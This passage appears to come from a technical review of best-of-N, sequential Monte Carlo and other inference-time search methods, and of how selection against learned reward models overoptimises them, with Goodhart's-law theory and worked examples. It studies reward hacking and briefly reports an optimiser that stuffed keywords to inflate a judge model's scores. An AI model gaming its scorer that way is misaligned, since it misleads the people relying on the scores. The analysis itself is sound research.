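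Beam search must save a smaller share of running time than of passes. Both it and random search run the finest scale, which takes the most compute, 195 times, so beam search saves only on the coarser scales. Both also score 195 pictures. With LLaVA-OneVision as the scorer, random search takes about 156 seconds to generate the pictures and 98 to score them. Even if every pass took equally long, beam search would take 84 seconds to generate its pictures and the same 98 to score them, saving 28% of the total time compared with 46% of the passes.

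### Going back to an earlier step

*Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026) lists 11 procedures for diffusion models, only two of which ever return to an earlier step. One is the tree search in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its depth-first version denoises one picture until the predicted score falls below a threshold, then adds noise to return to an earlier step and tries again. Difficult prompts therefore get more attempts than easy ones, which finish quickly.

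On five sets of 300 prompts, this search beat best-of-N with up to half the compute. However, Zhang and colleagues used oracle verifiers, which are specific to each task and measure what the benchmark grades. A learned preference model could give a bad picture a passing score and stop the search too early. It would also need a separate threshold for each prompt, as in rewind-and-repeat.

Zhang and colleagues also steered an unconditional image model towards a requested class by following a classifier's gradient, then selected the best of eight pictures. When they used the same classifier for steering and selection, an independent classifier recognised the requested class in 35.8% of the selected pictures. Using a second classifier for selection raised this to 49.2%. Two classifiers with only four pictures reached 37.5%, so in this test adding a second classifier helped more than doubling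 the compute to generate eight pictures.

### Text

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMC and best-of-N on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A small Qwen language model wrote the solutions, and a learned process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the steps. Both methods used 32 samples and returned the one with the highest final score. Each method ran 100 times per problem, and neither had access to the correct answers, which were used only to measure accuracy. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, both in MATH500 and in two years of AIME, a harder competition.

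This gain is therefore in true quality as well as proxy reward. However, methods that use the same number of samples may take different amounts of time, because the scorer is several times larger than the generator and SMC has to wait for all the particles each time it resamples.

*Sampling for Quality* (2026) compares methods by total tokens, a better measure of compute, on 82 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Best-of-N and ordinary sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) soon stopped improving as the number of tokens grew. SMC kept improving when it also rewrote low-scoring particles and accepted or rejected each rewrite using a probability rule.

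*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for diffusion language models, using the model's own probabilities as the score instead of a learned reward. With matched compute, SMC averaged 57.5 on four mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for best-of-N and 53.2 for a single sample.

### When each method has the advantage

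| Method | What it needs | Parallelism | Effect on diversity | Typical failure | Where it has won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished outputs only | Complete | None, since candidates are independent | Never draws the rare good output | FLUX, against local search and most SMC (proxy only); GenEval, against most alternatives |
| Pruning | Partial scores | High, with most memory used early | Survivors stay distinct | Drops a candidate that would have improved | Human ratings on three Stable Diffusion models |
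| SMC | Partial scores and a stochastic sampler | High, with pauses to resample | Large reduction | Copies of one particle take over | Mathematics problems |
| Best-of-N guidance | Partial scores | High, with pauses to score | Moderate reduction | Follows the wrong leader | GenEval on Stable Diffusion 1.5; mostly proxy reward on XL |
| Beam search over tokens | Partial outputs it can complete cheaply | Within each step | Keeps a few related beginnings | Overfits the scorer | Infinity, against random search |
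| Depth-first search | Partial scores and a threshold | One candidate at a time | Returns one output | Threshold too strict or too loose | Prompt matching with an oracle verifier |
| Evolutionary search | Finished outputs, and good noise vectors near one another | Within each round | Often a collapse | Settles in one region | Short runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (proxy only); human ratings of video |
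| Gradient methods | Intermediate states and a differentiable reward | Limited by memory | Varies | Exploits the scorer | Average ImageReward (proxy only) |

Independent sampling does well when candidates take little compute to generate, when partial outputs are poor predictors of final quality, or when someone is waiting for the answer and there is spare hardware. Its returns diminish as N grows, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes as a trade-off between reward and the resources used for generation. Other methods therefore have a stronger case at larger compute budgets.

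Resampling, pruning and guidance do well when early scores predict final ones while the output can still change. Kim and colleagues tested this by varying when the four guided steps of best-of-N guidance occurred. Guiding at around step 40 of 100 gave a GenEval score of 0.559, compared with 0.532 for plain best-of-N. Scores fell below plain best-of-N when guidance came at around step 20 (0.523), when the predictions are still blurry, or at around step 60 (0.526) or 80 (0.528), when the layout is already fixed.

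Evolutionary search does well when good noise vectors lie near one another.

### Results that do not fit

Two of these studies disagree about SMC, despite using the same generator, scorer and number of particles. For the best of four pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Kim and colleagues found that SMC beat best-of-N on ImageReward by 0.83 to 0.74, while Guimarães and Perona found that it lost by 0.64 to 0.66. The sampler probably explains much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues used a stochastic sampler for these figures, and when they switched to a deterministic one, SMC lost by 0.64 to 0.68. Guimarães and Perona ran SMC with a stochastic sampler and best-of-N with a deterministic one, so their comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the sampler. Resampling needs both good early scores and a sampler that lets copies diverge without lowering quality. On FLUX, Yu and colleagues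 found that a stochastic sampler with 105 steps produced worse pictures than the deterministic one with 35.

Pruning on FLUX seems to contradict the rule about early scores. After 20% of the steps, the ordinary reward models' ranking agreed with the final one on only about 63% of pairs of pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The retrained scorer raised the agreement to about 70%. Pruning can still work with such weak rankings because it only has to keep the eventual winner at that stage, not identify it, and the saved passes allow more than twice as many starts.

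The results on FLUX also don't fit the account of evolutionary search well. He et al. found that nearby noise vectors tend to give similar scores on FLUX, yet in Yu et al.'s test, searching near the best vector did worse than drawing new ones. The small budget is probably part of the reason. It allowed only three rounds of two neighbours, whereas the genetic algorithm that beat random search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 240 pictures per prompt. But budget can't be the whole explanation, because Ma et al. found that random search matched local search in a test with far more pictures.

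The hardest result to explain comes from mathematics. Golowich and colleagues proved that the distance between SMC's output distribution and the distribution of correct solutions is at most

H · √(C · (1 + D) / N)

where H is the number of steps, C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the chance of a correct answer, D measures the scorer's errors and N is the number of particles. The distance is total variation, which cannot exceed 1. With ten steps, C = 2, a perfect scorer and 32 particles, the bound is 2.5, so it guarantees nothing. It does predict that a more accurate scorer should help, and in a controlled test where the team knew the right values, larger scorer errors did go with larger sampling errors.

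Golowich and colleagues made a process reward model's scores more or less extreme on ten MATH500 problems. Settings that estimated the chance of success less accurately often led to more correct answers. The researchers suspect that extreme scores are better at removing wrong partial solutions, even though they also remove some kinds of correct solution. Losing those solutions would matter for sampling the whole distribution of correct solutions, but not for finding a single correct answer.

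## How does true quality change as search pressure rises?

True quality usually rises quickly over the first few candidates and then more slowly. With a weak reward model, it eventually falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Best-of-N with a stronger reward model still brought large gains at N = 256 on mathematics problems with known answers. Where quality peaks therefore depends on the reward model, and researchers have tried to predict the peak from the reward model's size and the amount of preference data used to train it.

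### A reward model in place of the human judge

Measuring this curve with human judges is expensive. Neighbouring values of N differ only slightly in quality, so each point on the curve needs a large number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of people. Their experiment had four steps:

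1. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions.
2. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters scored both replies, and the team labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the remaining comparisons.
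4. They ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the winner.

The gold score counts as true quality here. The proxies learn to predict it from comparisons, just as an ordinary reward model learns to predict what people prefer. The team shifted the scores so that unselected replies average zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the average unselected reply.

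### The law for best-of-N

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. This is a natural scale, because the highest average score that any method can reach with Gaussian scores is proportional to d. If the proxy made no mistakes, the gold score would follow something close to a straight line. They found a parabola instead:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the slope at the start, and β determines how quickly the curve bends downwards. Multiplying out gives αd − βd², which has the slope α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at

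d = α/(2β)

and substituting this back gives a peak gain of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the position of the maximum.) At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gain is back to zero and the selected reply is no better than an ordinary one.

The table shows what this means for N, with the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
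|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak is very flat. Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain, and going from 148 candidates to 1,000 loses less than 5% of that gain. By 60,000 candidates, the gain is about the same as with four. Stopping before the peak therefore loses little quality and saves a lot of computation.

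The team chose this formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they later ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000. This makes it much more credible than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. They had less success fitting the proxy reward, which rises almost linearly with d but bends enough that a straight line fits poorly.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses the standard KL formula for best-of-N, which gives too high a value when replies repeat. Repeats are likely among 60,000 draws, since some replies were as short as "A sponge". It is therefore safer to treat d, which is computed from this KL value, as a convenient function of N than as the true distance from the reference generator. The law also applies only to best-of-N, since reinforcement learning against the same proxy reward models followed a different formula.

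### What moves the peak

With the amount of training data fixed, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters in the proxy reward model. β fell as the proxies grew, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value.

The best N depends strongly on β. Doubling β to 0.4 in the example above moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 1, which lowers the best N from 148 to about 6 and halves the maximum gain to 0.40. With 148 candidates, the gain is then zero. An N that is ideal for one reward model can therefore give no gain with another, even when the two agree closely on ordinary replies.

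More preference data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on four times as many raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to search pressure, however each had reached that error, but they found only weak evidence for this.

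Generator size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it wrote better replies to begin with. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. With only two sizes tested, this suggests a general pattern but doesn't establish one.

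*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling* shows the same rise and fall in a small replication with open models. It used a 2.8-billion-parameter gold model and 1-billion-parameter proxies trained on 1,000 to 4,000 entries from the public AlpacaFarm dataset.

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that the gold score improved up to a certain N and then declined. The proxy reward models were weak, and their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.19 to 0.36 with the gold model's.

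### How much search the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reward model learns from M comparisons, and the search may move at most K nats from the reference generator. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

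σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit involving K is the usual one for any method that moves K nats from the generator. The limit involving M comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At most, the data can identify the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, whose expected maximum is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

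The smaller of the two limits applies. More search can help until K reaches roughly log(pM), after which only more data can. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting K close to log(pM). For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the recommended N grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. If p were one in a thousand, 3,000 comparisons would justify an N of about 7, and 300,000 would justify about 800. Nobody knows p, which is a simplified measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, so the result is more useful for deciding how to change N as the dataset grows than for choosing the initial N.

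The formula also doesn't predict a fall in true quality. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy that scores each response by its average gold reward given the data. More search against that proxy never lowers the gold reward on average, so the gain levels off rather than falling. A trained network can do worse than this ideal, and true quality can then decline.

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each M, they took the highest average gold reward across all values of N and compared it with several formulas.

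For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward (R² = 0.992), compared with R² values of 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Across all the proxies, R² for √(log M) was between 0.97 and 0.99 with exact labels, and about 0.95 to 0.96 when the team added random noise that reversed a third of the labels. The fit was equally good when they replaced best-of-N with the exponential weights of soft best-of-N.

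The results clearly rule out rapid growth with M, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the smallest proxy, log M had an R² of 0.990 with exact labels and fitted slightly better than √(log M) with noisy ones. Log M only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, so plotting √(log M) against it gives almost a straight line. The difference would matter for a much larger dataset. Another 500-fold increase in data would add as much reward as the last one if reward followed log M, but only 77% as much if it followed √(log M).

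Two features of the experiment limit its use for choosing N. The fits test the height of the peak but not its position, so they do not directly test the advice to set K near log(pM). The team also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

### Correct answers as the measure of quality

Accuracy on mathematics problems measures quality without a gold model. Schweisthal and colleagues generated 512 responses to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with three language models. They selected responses with OASST-RM, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project. As N grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For the strongest generator, Qwen3.5-4B, the best N was 1, which means no selection.

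They repeated the experiment with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from N = 1 to N = 256.

| Generator | OASST-RM | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

The two reward models are nearly the same size, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as their training data or starting model. The losses with OASST-RM are small enough to be chance, since half a percentage point is about seven problems out of 1,319, but the gains with Skywork are far too large for that.

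Other experiments found much larger falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also used OASST-RM to select from up to 512 candidate responses from Llama-3.2-3B.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the number of correct answers falls by nine-tenths from its peak. These figures measure the loss from the peak, while the previous table measures the change from N = 1. The two sets of results for Llama on GSM8K are compatible because a run can lose several points from its peak and still end up close to where it started.

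Yu, Wu and Block also tried two smaller versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell with both. A good result with one version of a reward model therefore does not guarantee a good result with a smaller one.

The other extreme is a reward model that ranks every output correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model is optimal for best-of-N at any N. With this model, adding candidates never lowers true quality, because the selected output is always the best one available. Real reward models lie between this ideal and OASST-RM on BigBench-Hard.

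The Skywork results are good evidence that overoptimisation need not matter at commonly used values of N, but weaker evidence that it never happens, because the comparison stops at N = 256. Under Gao and colleagues' law, a curve that peaks at N = 1,000 has 98% of its maximum gain at N = 256 and looks almost flat from there on.

### What human judges preferred

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with learned reward models up to N = 2,048, the highest N of any curve based on human judgement. Under heavy selection, quality fell much faster with ROUGE than with the learned models. This fits the gold-model experiments, in which better proxies allow more search before quality falls.

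That study also shows that a scorer can stop being useful as outputs improve. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from an ordinary fine-tuned model, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained with human feedback. The learned reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those latter comparisons.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found no sign of harm in human comparisons at N = 4, 16 and 64. They still recommended a moderate N, because the same computation could be used for a larger model instead. The most efficient combinations were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion.

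For images, *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compares pictures that five scorers selected from 16, 64 and 256 candidates. Pictures chosen with BLIP-2, a vision-language model that was poor at matching pictures to prompts, got worse as N grew. Some pictures chosen with ImageReward showed only part of the requested object. These are example pictures, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

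### Where the gold model and the averages mislead

A gold model is still a reward model and has its own errors. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy has 12 million parameters.

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A leaking pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
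| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 found the usual answer, a sponge. The gold model scores the pothole higher, so by its scores quality peaked at N = 30,000, though most people would put the peak at N = 10.

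Mistakes that the proxy and the gold model share are a more general problem. If both score long replies too highly, selecting longer ones raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement that people would not see. Gao and colleagues' proxies and gold model all came from the GPT-3 family, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by using a gold model based on Llama and proxies based on Qwen. Neither experiment accounts for the gap between the labels people give and what they want, so real overoptimisation could start earlier than these curves suggest.

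The average score is also a poor guide to how a single prompt behaves. The gold score for the riddle rises, falls and rises again, while the average over many prompts follows a smooth parabola.

Averages are even less informative when each answer is either right or wrong. As N grows, best-of-N converges on the answer with the highest proxy reward that the generator can produce, so accuracy on each problem approaches either 100% or zero. Suppose a generator solves each of ten problems 70% of the time, and the highest-scoring answer is correct for eight of them. With a very large N, average accuracy rises to 80%, but accuracy on the other two problems falls to zero.

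## Why does selection favour the reward model's mistakes?

A reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others, and the overrated ones are more likely to have the highest score. The selected output's score is therefore usually too high, even if the reward model is right on average. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this in robot control, where selection increasingly favoured overrated candidates as N grew.

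This explains why true quality rises more slowly than the proxy reward. A fall in true quality requires a particular kind of mistake.

### Noise shrinks the gain

Suppose the proxy reward is an output's true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An output can score 1.38 through quality, noise or both. Because quality and noise vary equally, its expected quality is half its score, or 0.69.

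In general, each extra point of proxy reward adds this much expected quality:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Gao and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that search pressure is divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If the noise had three times the variance of the quality, only a quarter of the proxy gain would be a real improvement in quality.

When quality and error have equal variances, the proxy rewards have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 64 candidates therefore has an average proxy reward of 2.34 × √2 = 3.3 and an average true quality of 1.7, compared with 2.3 with a perfect scorer. At N = 1,000, the noisy scorer's winner has an average proxy reward of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. Half of the gain in proxy reward is real however large N becomes, so extra candidates always raise average quality a little.

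Anyone who knows the two variances can correct the scores with Bayes' rule, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. The corrected score no longer overestimates the winner's quality on average, but the same picture still wins because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

Gao and colleagues found that gold scores did fall under heavy selection. They concluded that their reward models must have made some other kind of mistake, or that the noise did not fit these assumptions.

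### A rare mistake reverses it

Now suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 pictures exactly right, and the quality of those pictures follows the same bell curve. The remaining 1 in 1,000 contains a texture that always gets the top score, but its quality is −2, worse than about 98% of the others. Best-of-N selects a picture with this texture whenever at least one is among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

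| N | Chance that a fooling picture wins | Average true quality, rare mistake | Average true quality, noisy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.1 | 2.3 |

Quality peaks at about N = 80, and by N = 1,000 the selected picture is slightly worse on average than one chosen at random. As long as pictures that fool the reward model are unlikely to appear in the sample, each doubling of N nearly doubles the chance that one is selected, while the best ordinary picture improves less with each doubling.

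The usual test of a reward model, how often it ranks two random pictures correctly, would strongly favour the wrong scorer for a large search. The noisy scorer ranks them correctly 75% of the time, and the scorer with the rare mistake does so 99.8% of the time. More training data would help, but 2,000 comparisons contain only about four fooling pictures.

### Quality at the top of the ranking

Both examples are cases of a general rule in Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?* Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs whose proxy reward has rank u, where u = 0.99 means the 99th percentile. The winner's rank has density N · u^(N−1), so the average true quality of best-of-N is

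∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

With the noisy scorer, Q rises all the way to the top, but with the rare mistake it rises only until the 99.9th percentile and then drops to −2. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the curve of quality against N has no more turning points than Q does. If outputs with higher scores are always better on average, a larger N can't lower the quality.

The top of the ranking matters most, since the top 1% of outputs supplies 47% of the winners at N = 64. But a mistake confined to the very top is hard to detect at small N. A mistake that affects only the top fraction δ of outputs changes the average quality of best-of-N by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible quality. For the fooling pictures at N = 16, that limit is 1.6% of the range. So even if average quality rises up to N = 256, it may still fall by N = 1,000.

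The researchers also looked for such faults in public data, with 13 learned reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a programming benchmark. Selection with Eurus-RM-7B was most accurate at N = 2, and its accuracy had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. Selection with InternLM2-7B lowered accuracy from the start, and the loss reached 17.1 points.

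Faults large enough to show at N = 32 were uncommon but harmful. Ordinary ranking accuracy and the quality of the top eighth predicted about equally well where a smaller N would help. So the scorer that is 99.8% accurate but still dangerous is not typical of the failures in these data, though a pool of 32 responses is too small to reveal a one-in-1,000 mistake.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can make it diverge from the goal. Noise causes regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for the measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The fooling pictures are a case of extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

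Extremal Goodhart can happen because the learned relationship is too simple. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on replies in which longer ones are always better. It learns to reward length and keeps doing so past the point where extra length helps. Extremal Goodhart can also happen because the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit but read too low in stronger winds, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way.

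*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. Best-of-N leaves that range by making rare outputs more common, and the reward model was trained on few examples of such outputs.

The other two forms need more than selection. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, like a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. The optimiser described in the section on evolutionary search did something similar when it filled its explanations with keywords that raised a judge model's scores. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. In the standard story, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed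 cobras.

Gao and colleagues use these categories to interpret their law, R(d) = d(α − βd). They attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart, and the downward bend from the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. In 2022 they considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that the law might not hold for more capable ones.

### When large errors are too common

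Even noise that is independent of quality can cancel the gain from selection if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, whereas a bell curve is light-tailed.

The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows why the distribution of the reward model's errors matters by considering how an output most likely reached a very high score. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, and both follow standard bell curves. For a score of 8, a quality of 4 with an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 8, because one extreme value is much rarer than two moderately high ones. High scores then indicate some real quality. If quality still follows a bell curve but the density of large errors x falls only as 1/x⁴, a quality of 0 with an error of 8 is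 about 190 times as likely as an even split. A very high score then indicates a very large error and little about quality.

For quality with an upper limit and errors that are independent of it, Gui, Shao and colleagues prove what happens as N grows:

- With Gaussian errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the highest possible value.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it rises and then levels off.
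- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the generator's average.

Quality may not start to fall until N is large. In simulations up to N = 512, it fell clearly when the errors came from Student's t-distributions with six or fewer degrees of freedom, which have the heaviest tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually fall.

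El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. If output quality falls back to the generator's average, the weak law applies, because the user is no worse off than without a search.

Selection can reduce quality when the size of the reward model's error depends on the quality of the output, even if the errors are Gaussian. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that as N grows, the quality of the selected output approaches the quality level with the noisiest scores. If bad outputs have the noisiest scores, a large enough search does worse than choosing at random.

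Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show the same effect for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The highest wrong score overtakes the highest correct score at roughly

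N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. The reward model then scores the correct answer higher in 72% of pairs, but the formula puts the crossover at N = 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, the crossover moves to about 270,000. These figures are rough, and exact expected maxima put the crossover in the first case at about 100 answers of each kind. Still, a small change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can decide whether overoptimisation appears at any N that people use.

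### What a small KL budget allows

Many systems limit the KL divergence from the reference generator to protect against reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if these errors are heavy-tailed, no KL limit, however small, guarantees an improvement in true quality.

Their proof constructs a distribution that almost always behaves like the reference generator but very occasionally returns an output with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for large t. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in 200 adds at least 5 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats. With a threshold of one million, raising the probability to five in a million also adds at least 5, with a KL divergence of only 0.0001 nats. If the scores were Gaussian, a divergence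 of 0.07 nats could raise the average by at most 0.38 standard deviations.

True quality hardly changes, because almost every output is ordinary. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a companion essay, points out that someone watching the outputs might struggle to tell this system from the unmodified generator.

The table gives the main theorems. In each case, the proxy reward is the true quality plus an error.

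| Method | Tail of the error | Must error and quality be independent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution within a small KL limit | Heavy | No | Proxy reward can be arbitrarily high while quality stays near the generator's average, if quality is light-tailed |
| KL penalty reduced towards zero | Light | Yes | Quality rises without limit, if light-tailed quality has no upper limit |
| Keep only outputs above a proxy threshold | Heavier than that of quality | Yes | Quality returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises |
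| Keep only outputs above a proxy threshold | Lighter than exponential | Yes | Quality rises without limit, if it has no upper limit |

The first result shows that bad distributions exist within the KL limit, but not that training or search will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They expect trouble in many systems with a fixed KL limit, because making the rare errors more extreme raises the proxy reward without using more of the limit.

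Best-of-N can't produce the distribution in the first result unless N is at least five million. That distribution raises a probability from one in a billion to one in 200, and best-of-N can multiply a probability by at most N. The companion essay suggests capping the ratio of new to old probability directly to avoid the problem.

The difference matters even without heavy tails. Best-of-4, with a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, returns a fooling picture 0.4% of the time. A method that used the same 0.64 nats only to favour fooling pictures could return them 15% of the time. A KL budget that is safe for best-of-N may therefore be unsafe for evolutionary search or reinforcement learning, which do not cap the ratio as best-of-N does. Gao and colleagues likewise advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise.

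Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so heavy tails probably don't explain why quality falls in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely falls because error and quality are not independent. The fooling pictures, for example, are both overrated and bad. However, they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. They also expect heavier tails where rewards come from open-ended outcomes such as profits.

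### A limit on the loss

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how much overoptimisation can cost without assuming any particular shape for the errors. They compare best-of-N with a better policy, meaning some other way of producing outputs that has higher true quality. Once N is large enough relative to C, the average quality of best-of-N falls short of the better policy's by at most a constant times

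R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

R_max is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary outputs from the reference generator. C is higher when the generator covers the better policy's outputs poorly. It is the policy's probability of producing an output divided by the generator's, averaged over the policy's outputs. If the policy returns only the generator's best tenth of outputs, C is 10.

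The coverage term, which contains C/N, is the loss in quality from drawing too few candidates. It shrinks as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain an output as good as the policy's.

The error term, √(N · ε²), accounts for the reward model's errors. Best-of-N makes each output at most N times as likely, so the average squared error on selected outputs is at most N · ε², and the average size of the error is at most the square root of that.

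Leaving out constants and logarithms, with R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the terms are as follows.

| N | Coverage term | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 464 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The total is lowest when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), where the terms are similar in size. The best N is larger when the reward model is better, and also when coverage is poor, because good outputs are then harder to find. Nobody knows C or ε for a particular prompt, so the formula shows the trend but can't be used to calculate the best N.

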